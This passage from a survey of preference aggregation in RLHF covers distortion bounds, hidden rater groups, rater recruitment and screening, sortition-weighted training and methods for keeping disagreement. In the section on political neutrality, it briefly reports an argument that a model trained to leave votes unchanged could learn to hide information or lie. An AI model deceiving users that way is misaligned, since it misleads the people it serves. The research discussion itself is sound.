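Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026), in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, argue that the exponential loss isn't inherent in RLHF but comes from a mismatch between the answers that raters compare and the answers that the reference model writes. If the two distributions are the same, RLHF's distortion is of order $\beta$, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. Nika Haghtalab co-wrote both papers, so this one is partly a refinement of the earlier work.

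When answers appear at different frequencies in the comparisons and in the reference model's output, the distortion is of order $\beta B$, ignoring logarithmic factors, over what the team calls a representative range of penalty strengths. $B$ is an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency in the comparisons and its frequency in the model's output, so a thousandfold mismatch corresponds to a $B$ of only about 7. The team's summary for general readers describes the loss as "relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme".

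The mismatch in the earlier counterexample is extreme. F makes up 99% of the candidate answers, but the reference model's probability of writing F must be less than $10^{-32}$ for the KL limit in the proof, $\log 2$, to keep F below 1% of the tuned model's output.

The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. Gölz and colleagues allow any combination of candidate answers and reference model, and they put no cap on the fitted scores. Oko and colleagues limit the mismatch and analyse a version of RLHF that clips rewards, which caps the scores. Both papers assume that each rater follows a Bradley-Terry model with their own utilities. Gölz and colleagues had explicitly left open the case without a mismatch. They knew only that the distortion of standard RLHF is still at least about $\beta$ in that case, so NLHF may still be better by about a factor of two in the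 worst case.

A developer who samples candidate answers from the model about to be tuned is close to the favourable case, but one who reuses comparisons of other models' answers may not be. The diverse candidate sets that Zhang and colleagues recommend also deliberately create a mismatch, though probably a small one by this measure. If traditional answers are ten times as common among the candidates as in the model's ordinary output, the logarithm of the ratio is 2.3. A greater concern is that a model writing four contrasting answers together doesn't sample them independently, and Gölz and colleagues' unbounded example relies on dependent sampling. Their theorem shows that some designs with dependent sampling are harmful, but not that this one is.

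### Why a worst-case bound is not a forecast

Distortion describes the least favourable population that the assumptions allow, so none of these numbers is an estimate of how much welfare users of ChatGPT or Claude lose. Real users may be much easier to satisfy. The theory of Gölz and colleagues also considers one prompt at a time, lets the reward model give each answer any score, and focuses on the case of unlimited comparisons. Deployed models learn from limited data, generalize across prompts, and train on signals other than comparisons, which could make users' losses larger or smaller.

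A method with a better worst case can still do worse for some populations. With the flexible majority and raters who make no mistakes, NLHF produces A, and average welfare is 0.60. RLHF produces B, which raises the average to 0.94.

Averaging utilities requires the strong assumption that a utility of 0.9 means the same for one person as for another. The bounds also use the same $\beta$ for everyone. If some people make more mistakes than others for reasons unrelated to how strongly they feel, a method that infers strength of feeling from mistakes will estimate their preferences incorrectly.

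Finally, average utility doesn't show who loses. Halpern and colleagues compare two answers with the same average utility. The first gives everybody a utility of 2, while the second gives half the population 3 and the other half 1. Someone who cares about equality would prefer the first. Nash welfare, for instance, ranks it higher because it multiplies people's utilities instead of adding them. Gölz and colleagues accept this limitation and describe high average utility as necessary but not sufficient for serving a varied population well.

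### Groups that pooled data conceal

Pooling also hides which groups exist and what each one wants. When 73% of choices favour answer $a$, the raters may all mildly prefer it, or they may be split into firmly opposed groups. Collecting more anonymous comparisons of the same two answers won't show which is true.

*Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment*, a 2026 position paper, argues that when groups have conflicting preferences, pooled comparisons can't determine both the groups' sizes and their preferences, whatever the sample size. In a simulation, two groups had opposing preferences about five attributes of an answer. The pooled reward model learned weights close to zero, as if nobody cared about any of them. Its mean squared error was 0.008 for the pooled choices, but 0.06 to 0.07 for each group's choices.

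The simulated groups were designed to have opposing preferences, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often real groups conflict this sharply. But it shows that a developer can't detect the problem by checking how well the reward model fits the pooled data. The paper proposes that researchers who claim to serve diverse groups should disclose which groups the data contain, what they inferred about preferences within each group, how much the data leave undetermined, and how much the results depend on the assumed mixture of groups.

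### Questions that would reveal more

Asking each rater the same question twice can show whether raters share a mild preference or are firmly split. When 73% of choices favour $a$, about 53% of raters ($0.73^2$) will choose it both times if they share a mild preference, compared with 73% if they are firmly split. This works only if the two answers are independent, because people who remember their first choice may repeat it.

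Shirali and colleagues used pairs of comparisons by the same rater to approximately correct DPO, bringing its target closer to average welfare. They also found a loss function that yields exactly the best model if every type of user has judged every pair. They proved, however, that any loss function with this guarantee must ignore pairs on which the types disagree. Using those pairs requires training separate reward models for individuals, which takes more computing and storage.

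Halpern and colleagues report that, in models where utility depends on a fixed list of features, one comparison per rater isn't enough to distinguish an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify all the types of rater and how common each one is, even if the two comparisons are about different answers. A developer could then optimize any measure of welfare, including one that gives priority to the people who are worst off.

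Asking raters to pick the best of three answers can help in a similar way. Suppose half of the raters rank three eulogies as funny, conventional, solemn, and the other half rank them in the reverse order. Each eulogy wins half of its comparisons with each of the others, as it would if nobody had a preference. But when raters choose the best of the three, the conventional eulogy never wins, whereas indifferent raters would choose it a third of the time. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that, under suitable conditions, best-of-three choices determine the distribution of utilities almost completely.

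If raters never make mistakes, more rankings of A, B and C would not have helped in the loan example. Each person gives the same ranking whether the majority is flexible or insistent, so we would need other evidence of how strongly people feel. Response times might provide this, since people may decide faster when they have a strong preference. They are easy to record, but a slow choice may also mean that the important difference was hard to spot, as in Xing's "hard because hidden" cases.

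### Estimates from real preferences

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about who gains and who loses. It uses people's choices about kidney allocation, food donation distribution, trolley problems, and chatbot answers. The chatbot choices came from 2,387 raters in Community Alignment who had each made at least 20 comparisons.

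The method assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features, with weights $\theta_n$ for person $n$. For Community Alignment, the team reduced the answers to 15 interpretable features and estimated each rater's weights from that rater's own choices. A model's effect on everybody can then be summed up in one list of numbers $\psi$, called its impact, which describes how much of each feature the model's choices deliver. Person $n$'s welfare is

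$$U_n=\theta_n\cdot\psi$$

The "impact space" is the set of all impacts that some model could achieve. Because welfare is a linear function of impact, the team could calculate exactly which achievable impact is best on average and how each person would fare under different training methods. Zero welfare corresponds to choosing between the two answers at random, so a person with negative welfare would be better off with a coin flip.

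On the Community Alignment data, welfare varied widely between people under standard RLHF, and some people's welfare was negative. The same was true of the model with the highest average welfare. So some of the harm comes from using a single model for people who disagree with each other, and would remain even if RLHF maximized average welfare.

Wojtowicz and colleagues then set a minimum level of welfare for everyone. This removed the worst outcomes but lowered average welfare, and higher minimums lowered it further. The drop came from protecting a small number of people, which required choices that most others disliked.

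These figures are welfare estimates, and the team didn't train a language model or ask people how satisfied they were. The fitted weights correctly predicted 74.5% of the Community Alignment raters' held-out choices. The method treats people who choose more consistently as having stronger preferences, so a careful rater with mild tastes may look like someone with a lot at stake. Assuming that utility is a weighted sum of features seems to matter less. When the team allowed for curved relationships between features and utility, decisions based on the simpler model lost 4% of the achievable welfare on Community Alignment and about 1% on the kidney data.

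The paper also proves that if users' questions resemble those in the training data, standard RLHF gives each person the same expected welfare as a model that picks a rater at random for each question and copies that rater's choice. This result assumes that the RLHF model chooses between two answers with the probabilities its scores imply. A small penalty weight $\lambda$ would make it choose the higher-scoring answer more often.

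Copying random raters can lose a lot of welfare when a small group cares intensely about something that a large majority mildly opposes, because the majority will usually prevail. In theory there is no limit to this loss, but Wojtowicz and colleagues found that a closely related method lost only a limited share of the achievable welfare on their four datasets. The result also means that someone who judges twice as many answers to a given kind of question has twice as much influence.

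## Whose preferences are collected, and does changing the raters change the model?

If people who judge more answers have more influence, it matters a great deal whom a company hires. OpenAI found raters for InstructGPT through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what five companies had published about fine-tuning, reports that about 53% of InstructGPT's raters were Southeast Asian and 17% were American. Three quarters were under 35, and about 90% had a degree.

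The raters for Anthropic's 2022 dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness all lived in the United States, and 68% were White. About 80% were 45 or younger, and over 70% had a degree. So the two companies trained their models on the preferences of quite different groups, though both groups were younger and better educated than the general public.

### Screening and instructions

OpenAI's screening favoured people who agreed with its researchers. In the test, applicants flagged sensitive text, ranked answers and wrote replies to delicate prompts. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) reports that the researchers tended to reject anyone who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. This doesn't seem to have made the raters more uniform. The screened raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for unscreened people whom Ouyang and colleagues hired from the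 same suppliers.

In 2022, Anthropic did almost the opposite. It chose workers for how varied and sophisticated their conversations with the model were, and let them largely decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. But it kept only comparisons where the rater chose something stronger than the weakest available preference, so the weakest preferences had no influence on the reward model. Filtering like this can matter as much as hiring. Ghafouri and colleagues, for example, changed many majority verdicts just by removing inconsistent raters.

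Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. In the first, which Coyne calls extension, raters apply the company's judgment to cases its staff don't have time for. In the second, they provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. In the third, they have some authority to decide how the model should behave because they represent the public. InstructGPT's raters mostly had the first role, and Anthropic's were closer to the second.

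A developer should word the question to suit the rater's role. "Which answer fits company policy?" suits extension, "Would most people find this offensive?" suits evidence, and "Should the system be able to write this?" leaves the decision to the rater. Many instructions leave the role unclear. For example, OpenAI asked its raters to make sure answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. One rater might apply OpenAI's idea of harm, another their own, and another a guess at what most people think. Coyne suggests this confusion may partly explain why raters so often disagree.

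Companies have since published much less about their raters. Chalkidis found no further information about how OpenAI hired or selected raters for GPT-4 through GPT-5. Google reported that it considers diversity of gender, age and ethnicity in certain data projects, but it isn't clear whether these include preference data. Outsiders therefore can't tell how closely today's raters resemble those of 2022.

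Working conditions might also affect the data. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) hypothesizes that raters' psychological state influences which answers they prefer. Developers would probably not notice this bias, because they usually test a reward model by checking whether it predicts further choices by the same workers, and those choices would have the same bias. AI judges could also pick up the bias and pass it on after the workers had left. Even as a hypothesis, this gives companies a practical as well as an ethical reason to care how their raters are treated.

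### Whose opinions do models express?

Researchers first studied this question by giving models opinion polls. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues compared language models' answers to US poll questions with those of 60 demographic groups. The models' answers differed from the groups' about as much as Democrats' and Republicans' answers differ on climate change. Some models tuned on human feedback leaned left, and the models represented the opinions of people over 65 especially poorly. That year, researchers at Anthropic also built a dataset called GlobalOpinionQA from international surveys. By default, their model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. When they asked it to answer as someone from another country would, its answers moved closer to that country's but sometimes relied on stereotypes.

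These results are about models that companies replaced long ago. The five-country survey of everyday prompts is more recent and also found that models leaned one way, but even its newest models date from early 2025.

Comparing a model with the public can't show that raters caused any difference between them, because the difference could also come from the pretraining text, the example answers or the company's written policies. To separate these causes, researchers need to know who made each choice, and public preference data rarely include that. PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, is an exception. It contains conversations that about 1,500 people from 75 countries had with 21 models, along with the participants' ratings and demographic details.

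### How differently do groups judge harm?

Which group a company hires as raters matters mainly if groups judge answers differently. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, measured such differences for AI-generated images. They recruited 637 people in 30 groups of similar size, one for every combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. Each person saw about 50 of 1,000 images, with the prompts that had produced them, and rated how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought others would find it.

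The average differences were modest. The probability that a woman gave an image a higher harm score than a man did was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability that a Black rater gave a higher score than a White rater was 0.57. For the youngest and oldest age bands, the probability was 0.503, a statistically significant difference but one far too small to matter. The gaps were even narrower when people judged how harmful others would find an image.

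Some combinations of traits made more of a difference. Black raters aged 18 to 27 agreed with one another 1.39 times as much as they agreed with other raters, while the ratio for all raters of that age was 1.04.

Even modest differences can change a decision. Safety teams often average the scores of three to five raters, so Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five. Of the 450 images that involved bias or stereotypes, a panel of only South Asian, only Latinx or only Black raters was likely to flag 24 to 28 that a panel of raters from outside that group would pass. This is only about 5 or 6% of the images, but it matters more to people whose ethnic group the images depict.

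The team also compared these raters with people trained to apply a safety policy. The trained raters missed many images that the diverse group considered harmful, especially images involving bias. However, the way the team chose the images made this result likely. Each image had been submitted as unsafe, and five trained raters had then judged it. The team first chose images that two of the five had called unsafe, then images that only one had called unsafe. So most of the images were ones that a majority of the trained raters had already called safe. The team also didn't know the trained raters' demographics, so it couldn't separate the effect of their training from that of their backgrounds.

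### Training models on one group's ratings

Differences between raters might disappear during training. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* by fine-tuning models on different groups' ratings. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five chatbot answers on gender-related subjects, using a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. Some answers were offensive because an uncensored model wrote them, sometimes with instructions such as to answer as a believer in patriarchy.

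The researchers report that men rated the answers "18% less toxic" than women did. This figure is a difference in odds, so the gap is smaller than it sounds. If half of the women called an answer toxic, about 45% of the men would. If half of the White raters called an answer emotionally aware, about 59% of the Black raters would. If half of the liberals called it emotionally aware, about 56% of the conservatives would.

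The team then used DPO to train seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from two contrasting groups. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from the trained models for toxicity, from 0 to 1, and marked whether it was emotionally aware. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings gave emotionally aware answers about 5 percentage points more often than models trained on conservatives', and models trained on White and Black raters' ratings differed by about the same amount. All three differences were statistically significant.

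The result shows which models came closer to GPT-4o-mini's standard of emotional awareness, not that liberal or White raters produce more emotionally aware models. Conservative and Black raters had seen more emotional awareness in the original answers than the others did, so the groups may just have different standards. The team checked GPT-4o-mini's scores against those of two human experts on 50 answers and found 85% agreement, but the experts had their own standards too.

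The statistics also make the effects look more certain than they are. All seven models learned from the same two sets of ratings, so they aren't seven independent tests of how women's feedback, for example, changes a model. Only 138 of the participants were Black. And because each participant rated five answers drawn at random, the two groups' ratings partly covered different answers. Researchers could estimate how much of the difference is due to chance by splitting the raters at random and training a model on each half.

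Decisions about how to process the ratings often had larger effects than the raters' gender did. This table shows how much training reduced toxicity compared with the untuned models:

| Treatment of the ratings | Rating scale | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5 points | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings of each answer | 5 points | −0.229 |
| Take the majority rating | 5 points | −0.158 |
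| Keep one rater's rating | 5 points | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | 5 points | −0.039 |
| Keep every rating | 3 points | −0.225 |
| Keep every rating except neutral ones | 2 points | −0.198 |

Ali and colleagues emphasize that keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did, and they conclude that disagreement contains useful information about safety. The results only weakly support that conclusion, because averaging removes disagreement as thoroughly as majority voting does, yet it worked almost as well as keeping every rating. A simpler explanation is that both successful methods used all the ratings, whereas the others discarded some information. With about three raters per answer, there was often no majority, and the team broke ties at random. Raters were unanimous on only about 15% of the answers, so models trained only on unanimous answers had very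 little to learn from.

The comparison of scales has a similar weakness. Every rater used the five-point scale, and the team merged its categories afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have answered a yes-or-no question. The choice of algorithm also mattered. When the team trained models for both low toxicity and emotional awareness, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO by only 0.020.

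### Choosing raters by lottery

A developer could also try to make the raters resemble the whole public. Citizens' assemblies often do this by sortition, or choosing members by lottery. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, applied the idea to 1,394 PRISM raters. They set quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age so that a panel would resemble US adults. The largest panel that could meet the quotas had 145 members. Many panels would qualify, so they used an algorithm to design a lottery over them that makes the least likely rater's chance of selection as high as possible, then the second least likely rater's, and so on.

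The team used this lottery in two ways. The "Hard Panel" method draws one panel and trains only on its members' choices. If $L_i$ is the average DPO loss on rater $i$'s comparisons and $S$ is a panel of $k$ people, the method minimizes

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in S}L_i$$

Each member counts equally, no matter how many comparisons they made. The "Soft Panel" method keeps everybody's choices but weights each rater by $q_i$, their chance of selection. Because rater $i$ is on the panel with probability $q_i$, the average of the Hard Panel loss over all possible draws is

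$$\mathbb{E}_S\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in S}L_i\right]=\frac{1}{k}\sum_i q_i L_i$$

which is exactly what the Soft Panel method minimizes. If a rater's traits are common among PRISM participants but rare among US adults, their $q_i$ is low and their choices count for less.

Sana and colleagues compared these two methods with ordinary DPO on all of PRISM, DPO on PRISM's own representative US sample of 230 raters, and no fine-tuning. They used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. To represent the public's values, they used 75 principles that about 1,000 US adults had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the five models' answers to each question, repeating the ranking five times with the answers in a different order.

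The ranking from best to worst was the same at every model size: Hard Panel, PRISM's US sample, Soft Panel, all of PRISM, and the untuned model. With 8 billion parameters, the Hard Panel model beat the model trained on all of PRISM 61.8% of the time and the one trained on the US sample 57.6% of the time. The Soft Panel model beat the model trained on all of PRISM 52.0% of the time (95% confidence interval: 50.6 to 53.4%).

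The Hard Panel result is weaker evidence for representative panels than it appears. Every model trained for the same number of steps, equal to two passes through the full dataset. The panel made only a tenth as many comparisons, so its model saw each one about 20 times, while the model trained on the US sample saw each of its comparisons about 12 times. The ranking of the fine-tuned models therefore matches both how representative their raters were and how small and often repeated their data were. When the team retrained these two models for fewer steps, the order stayed the same, but the Hard Panel model still made about 12 passes through its data. Training a model in the same way on comparisons from 145 randomly chosen PRISM raters would help separate the two explanations.

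The panel matched US demographics, but only 56 of its 145 members were in the United States, and 27 were in the United Kingdom. If resemblance to the US public explains the gain, it's odd that this panel did better than PRISM's own US sample. The team also drew only one panel, so the confidence intervals don't measure how much the result would vary between panels.

The comparison between the Soft Panel model and the model trained on all of PRISM is better controlled, because both used the same 57,750 comparisons. It also shows the smallest effect. The Soft Panel method still changed two things at once, by adjusting for demographics and by stopping prolific raters from counting for more than others.

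GPT-5.2 both wrote the questions and judged the answers. Its repeated rankings were fairly consistent with each other, but that doesn't show that the US public would have ranked the answers the same way. GPT-5.2 may also have ranked some answers higher because they were clearer or more competent in general.

### Who should have a say?

So far there is only weak evidence that more representative raters would make a model's answers much better. But better answers are only one reason to want such raters. If people are entitled to a say in how a system that affects them behaves, they are entitled to it even when it changes little. Conitzer and colleagues argued in a 2024 position paper that social choice theory should guide how developers handle conflicting feedback, though the theory can be used to compare voting rules only after someone has decided who the voters are.

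#### The case for a representative sample

A contractor has no obvious right to decide how a chatbot should speak to millions of strangers. Coyne argues that a randomly chosen, representative group could have some authority to do so, as a "mini-legislature", though the company would probably also have to agree to it. Its members wouldn't have to be right, any more than voters do. But if a company selects raters because they agree with its staff, or overrules them when it dislikes their choices, they lose the independence their authority depends on. Coyne warns that such a company could still advertise the process as the public's decision and so appear less responsible for any harm that results.

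Another argument for a representative sample is that it provides evidence of what a population thinks. A developer who wants to know whether Americans would find a joke offensive would naturally ask a cross-section of them. It should record the share who object, because a majority verdict would hide how many do. People may really disagree, so low agreement between raters isn't a sign of poor data here.

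#### Demographics are a poor substitute for views

Matching a panel to the population by age, gender and ethnicity doesn't guarantee that it matches the population's opinions. Agreement on toxicity within each of the groups that Ali and colleagues compared was between 0.33 and 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, so one member's rating would be a fairly weak guide to another's. The quotas in the sortition study didn't include political views. They also treated each attribute separately, so a panel could have the right numbers of older people and of Muslims without including any older Muslims.

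This objection is stronger against quotas than against random sampling. A large random sample of the population will tend to include views in the right proportions, even views nobody thought to list. Quotas applied to volunteers balance only the listed traits, and people who sign up for online studies may differ from everyone else in other ways. But true random samples are much more expensive, and people can still decline to take part.

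#### Who is the public?

It also isn't obvious which population a sample should represent. *Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026) discusses this problem for public feedback on AI, mainly as a way to evaluate systems. One option is to study users, since most of a chatbot's effects reach the world through them. Their conversations show how they use it, but not why or what happened afterwards. Users can also have quite different attitudes from other people. Dai describes poll results in which AI experts and users of Claude were generally positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was generally negative. A company that counted only its users would leave out many of the people with objections.

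Another option is to recruit study participants, which lets researchers ask more detailed questions. Dai points out that a typical academic study pays at most $10 an hour, less than the minimum wage in 30 US states, and that it is hard to know how this affects who takes part. Rastogi and colleagues paid more, $22.50 for a task that took 37 minutes on average. A third option is to let anybody report a problem. This can reveal harms that no researcher thought to ask about, but it gives more influence to people with the time and motivation to complain.

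Choosing whose preferences to collect is harder because companies offer the same models in many countries. A US panel may be reasonable for a chatbot used only in the United States, but if every person in the world counted equally, Americans would make up about 4% of the panel. Few companies would accept that weighting, and perhaps few governments would either.

#### When expertise matters

For factual questions, a representative sample may be the wrong group to ask. Most people can't tell whether a chatbot has given the correct dose of a medicine, however fairly we select them. By Condorcet's jury theorem, adding raters makes a majority vote more accurate if they judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. If each rater has a 70% chance of being right, a majority of five is right 84% of the time, and a majority of 25 is right 98% of the time. But if each rater is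 right only 40% of the time, for example because the wrong answer sounds more confident, a larger group is more likely to be wrong. The theorem also doesn't apply to questions on which people want different things.

People can also have expertise without professional qualifications. Coyne notes that people in a particular situation can often foresee harms that outsiders miss. In the earlier example of the college-advice chatbot, low-income students know best how not hearing about the Pell Grant would hurt them. A representative sample of customers would include some of these students, but the other raters would outvote them. To discover harms, a developer needs to recruit a wide range of raters and take a warning seriously even when only a few of them raise it.

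#### What weight should each person get?

Giving everyone equal weight is the obvious starting point, but majority rule is much harder to defend when the same minority loses every time than when the people who lose on one question win on others. Coyne allows for weighting by group in such cases, as Ouyang and colleagues did for text that strongly affects a minority. Weighting is technically easy with the Soft Panel method, because a developer only has to multiply each rater's loss by a number. The number is much harder to justify, since somebody has to decide who is affected and how strongly.

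Coyne's main recommendation is to have different groups of raters judge different things, instead of looking for one group that can judge everything. For an answer about end-of-life care, doctors could check the medical facts, patients and relatives could judge whether the tone is kind, and a representative panel could decide how the chatbot should handle the moral disagreement. The company's own staff could check that the answer follows its policies. This seems much more sensible than asking one contractor which of two answers is better overall. The company would still have to decide which questions go to which group and how to combine the results. In the documents that Chalkidis surveyed, developers usually set the objectives themselves, with little or no discussion of why the choice should be theirs.

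## Can a model be trained to keep disagreement instead of averaging it?

Even a perfectly representative panel of raters would disagree, and standard training would still fit one score to all of them. Researchers have proposed many ways to keep the disagreement instead, but they mean different things by keeping it, and a method that succeeds in one sense can fail in another.

### Three targets for one question

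*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of the field, uses an example to distinguish three goals defined in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024). Somebody asks a chatbot whether their city should expand its car-free streets. In this invented city, 50% of people want to expand them broadly, 30% want to expand them with exemptions, and 20% want to keep things as they are.

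Under Overton pluralism, the model presents every reasonable position, so a good reply explains all three. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas the public considers acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it.

Under steerable pluralism, the model follows a stated perspective. If the user asks it to put people with limited mobility first, for example, it should reason from that priority, even if the conclusion is unpopular.

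Under distributional pluralism, the model gives each answer as often as the population does. If half of the population favored broad expansion, 30% favored exemptions and 20% favored no change, the model would recommend each option in the same share of its replies, and any one user would see only one position.

The right target depends on the use. Sorensen and colleagues suggest Overton pluralism for advice, steerable pluralism for customization, and distributional pluralism for simulating a population, for example to pilot a survey. A model that lists every position may create a false balance, and one that follows a particular perspective may stereotype the people who hold it. A model that matches a population will repeat harmful opinions as often as people in that population hold them.

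Standard preference tuning is badly suited to the distributional target, because with a small penalty weight $\lambda$ the tuned model almost always gives the majority's answer. In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues reported early evidence that standard tuning reduces distributional pluralism. Standard tuning may encourage Overton answers if raters like them, but developers can also train for these answers directly. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning method for training a single small model to give several perspectives.

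### Equal approval on political questions

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes "maximum equal approval" as a more specific target for controversial political questions. A developer surveys people on each side and asks whether an answer fairly includes their view, even if it also includes others. The best answer is the one that all sides approve of equally, at the highest rate possible.

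Suppose 95% of supporters of car-free streets and 45% of opponents think one answer is fair, while 65% of each side think another is. If the sides are equally large, the first answer has the higher average approval, 70% against 65%, so a pooled score would favour it, while Stray's rule picks the second.

Equal approval allows a model to change people's minds, as long as both sides think the answer treated them fairly. People sometimes should change their minds when they hear a good argument. Stray considers training a model to have no effect on how people vote, and argues that such a model would learn to resist any change of opinion, if necessary by hiding information or lying.

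Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that true neutrality is neither feasible nor always desirable, partly because people understand it differently. They argue that developers can only approximate it. Maximum equal approval is best understood as one such approximation. Somebody still has to decide what the sides are, which is difficult when a dispute has five sides or one side is tiny. A side could also withhold approval from any answer that contradicts a false belief. Stray accepts that the process won't always give an ideal result and defends it as a democratic default. One advantage of the proposal is that researchers can measure it. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, designed a study to test the definition, with 7,434 participants and 208,152 evaluations of AI responses.

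### Predicting a spread of scores

The methods for training on disagreement differ mainly in which part of the standard procedure they change. Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced along with their analysis of hidden context, changes what the reward model returns. In one version, it gives each answer a mean score $m$ and a standard deviation $s$ instead of a single number. If raters preferred $a$ to $b$, the loss is

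$$-\log\Phi\left(\frac{m(a)-m(b)}{\sqrt{s(a)^2+s(b)^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic one. Suppose $a$ leads by 1 on average. If both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that $a$ wins 92% of comparisons. If one of them is 3, the prediction falls to 63%. An answer that some raters love and others hate will win a middling share of comparisons against good and bad rivals alike, and a wide spread fits that pattern better than any single score could.

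The spreads for a whole dataset can be summarized as the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between answers, with the rest coming from hidden context. In Anthropic's dataset, this share was 0.89 for helpfulness comparisons and 0.77 for harmlessness comparisons, but only 0.53 when the team mixed the two. So the method detected that raters had applied two different criteria without being given that information.

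A developer can inspect the answers with the widest range of predicted scores, or train the language model to be cautious about them. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried the second option by scoring each answer at the bottom 1% of its predicted range. The best of these cautious models preferred the harmful reply on 13.4% of jailbreak prompts, compared with 25.1% for the standard reward model, and was only 2 percentage points less accurate about helpfulness. The gain came from the caution, because the same model without it preferred the harmful reply 32.1% of the time.

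Caution makes sense when people disagree about whether an answer is dangerous. When they just have different tastes, caution penalizes answers that some of them love, such as the funny eulogy. The spread also doesn't show who is on which side, or whether raters firmly disagreed or rated carelessly.

### Several rewards, and the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, fit several reward models. They start with a guess at each one, assign every rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices, refit each model to the raters assigned to it, and repeat. If $r_u$ is the reward model for group $u$, the language model then maximizes

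$$\max_\pi\;\min_u\;\mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

At each step, training finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the model to raise it.

The team first showed that a single reward model can predict a minority's preferences poorly. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters with different preferences. When the groups were the same size, the reward model predicted each group's choices about 70% of the time. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

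The next test compared the tuned language models on three pairs of groups, again with GPT-4 as the judge. With MaxMin-RLHF, the less satisfied group preferred the tuned model to the original 57.5%, 54.5% and 55.6% of the time. With a single reward trained on a ten-to-one mix, the minority did so only 45 or 46% of the time. But MaxMin-RLHF had learned from equal numbers of raters in each group, so the fairer comparison is with a single reward trained on an equal mix, which reached 52.0%, 53.7% and 52.6%. The remaining gains are small for a test on 50 prompts.

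In another experiment, 80% of simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Standard RLHF produced long, positive reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced short, positive ones. This is an easy case because a review can be both positive and short. When preferences conflict, MaxMin-RLHF still produces one model for everybody, and that model can't fully satisfy both groups.

Taking the minimum requires comparing scores between reward models to find the worst-off group, but the groups' choices don't determine the zero point of each group's scores. Shirali and colleagues raised the same difficulty for individuals. Developers therefore need a convention, such as measuring each group's gain from the reference model, and the convention affects which group gets priority.

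### Inferring types of rater

Sorting raters into groups can be useful by itself, since a developer could train a separate model for each group. Chakraborty and colleagues sorted the simulated raters perfectly into their two groups after four rounds, but real raters are harder to sort.

Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, tried this using choices from 21 of the people who had judged Reddit summaries for OpenAI. They learned a list of 16 numbers for each rater, split the raters into two clusters with similar lists, and fitted a reward model to each cluster to make its raters' choices as probable as possible. The pooled reward model predicted 52.1% of held-out choices, and the cluster models predicted 53.2% and 52.7%. All three results are so close to guessing that they provide little evidence about whether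 clustering works. Summaries may also be a poor place to look for different values, because people have less reason to disagree about a summary than about a moral question.

Clusters also force each person into one type. Latent-preference models instead give each person a position on several shared dimensions, such as how much they care about brevity and about warmth. In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) learn these dimensions from anonymous comparisons, then ask each new user a few questions to estimate their position. They tested the method on simulated control tasks, not on language models.

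A third approach keeps the proportions of disagreement without sorting raters into groups. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) describes a 2025 method by Halpern and colleagues that learns a collection of reward functions. If 73% of raters prefer $a$ to $b$, about 73% of the functions should score $a$ higher. The method needs neither the raters' identities nor a list of groups.

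Wu and Bodhwani warn that an inferred type that predicts choices well may not correspond to any real community or stable value. If a type is given a name, such as "traditionalists", they recommend checking that it reappears in a fresh sample of raters, that it predicts answers to new questions, and that people agree with the name.

### Letting the strength of preferences vary

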